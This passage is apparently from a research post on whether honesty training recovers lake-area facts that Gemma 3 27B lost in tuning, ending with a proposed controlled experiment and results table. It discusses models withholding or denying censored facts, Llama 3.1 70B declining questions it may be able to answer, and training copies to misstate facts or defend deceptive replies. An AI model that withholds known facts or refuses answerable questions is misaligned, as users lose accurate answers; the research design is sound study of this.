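The results on censored subjects offer little evidence that honesty training would also recover the areas that Gemma 3 27B stopped giving after tuning, because the facts tested were mostly well known. Casademunt and colleagues asked for questions about the best-known aspects of each subject. They also kept a reference fact only if GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, mentioned it in at least 3 of 20 answers, which would exclude most obscure facts.

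Censorship also covers whole subjects, so a model could learn it as a general habit of avoiding or denying certain things. Training that weakens this habit can then bring out many facts at once, even if the training data mentions none of them. Nothing suggests that Gemma has a habit of hiding lake areas. It rarely declines to answer factual questions, and its most common answer is often a wrong number. If it consistently gives that number to neutral questions, then by MASK's definition the number is its belief, and an honest model would state it.

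Honesty training could make such a model look much better without improving its recall. If it taught the tuned Gemma 3 27B to decline to give 30 of the 41 areas it got wrong in chat, the model would give only 11 wrong answers, but it would still give 59 correct ones.

The inference is more plausible for very cautious models such as Llama 3.1 70B, which may have been able to answer some of the SimpleQA questions it declined. Training it to decline only when it can't answer might bring those answers out.

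Honesty training might also improve recall as a side effect. Zheng and colleagues found that retraining a model on some old facts brought back others, so honesty data that contains many factual questions could do the same. If so, training on the same questions without any honesty content should work about as well. Base and tuned models represent the difference between true and false statements in nearly the same way, which may help, but a model that can recognise the right answer may still be unable to produce it.

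### An experiment to separate honesty from recall

None of these studies compares two copies of one base model that differ only in whether their tuning included honesty data. Researchers could start from a checkpoint that hasn't seen any instruction data and give both copies the same instruction tuning. One copy would also get, say, 5,000 honesty examples, and the other would get 5,000 ordinary chat examples. Both sets would have the same total length and be written by the same model, since the DeepSeek control suggests that the source of the answers matters. Neither set should mention the test facts.

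A third copy could be trained on the honesty examples with the admissions reversed, so that the assistant defends its deceptive replies and disowns its honest ones. If this copy improved as much as the first, the first copy's improvement would have little to do with honesty.

It would also help to include facts that the models are known to withhold. Before adding either dataset, the researchers could train every copy to misstate the areas of lakes in one country, then check that the models could still give the true areas in another format. If honesty data brought back those areas but not the ones lost in ordinary tuning, it would work against withholding but not poor recall for the same type of fact.

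The researchers would first ask the base model for all the areas. They would then compare the tuned copies on open recall, the most they can recall across many samples (after allowing for lucky guesses), calibration and abstention. They would count abstentions separately for areas the base model can and can't give.

Different combinations of results would have different explanations:

| Result for the copy with honesty data | Likely explanation |
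| --- | --- |
| Better open recall, same ceiling | It states more of the areas that both copies can produce |
| Better open recall, higher ceiling | It can produce more of the areas, perhaps because it lost fewer in tuning |
| Same recall and ceiling, better calibration | It is more honest about its limits but no better at recalling areas |
| More abstention on areas the base model gives reliably | It has become too cautious, or it can no longer recall them |

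The test would need more than 100 places. With 1,000, the standard error of the difference between two copies would fall from about 7 points to about 2. The researchers should also run each type of training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models. They should ask each question twice, once allowing "I don't know" and once requiring a number. Otherwise, a copy that had only become more cautious would seem to have forgotten the areas it declined to give.
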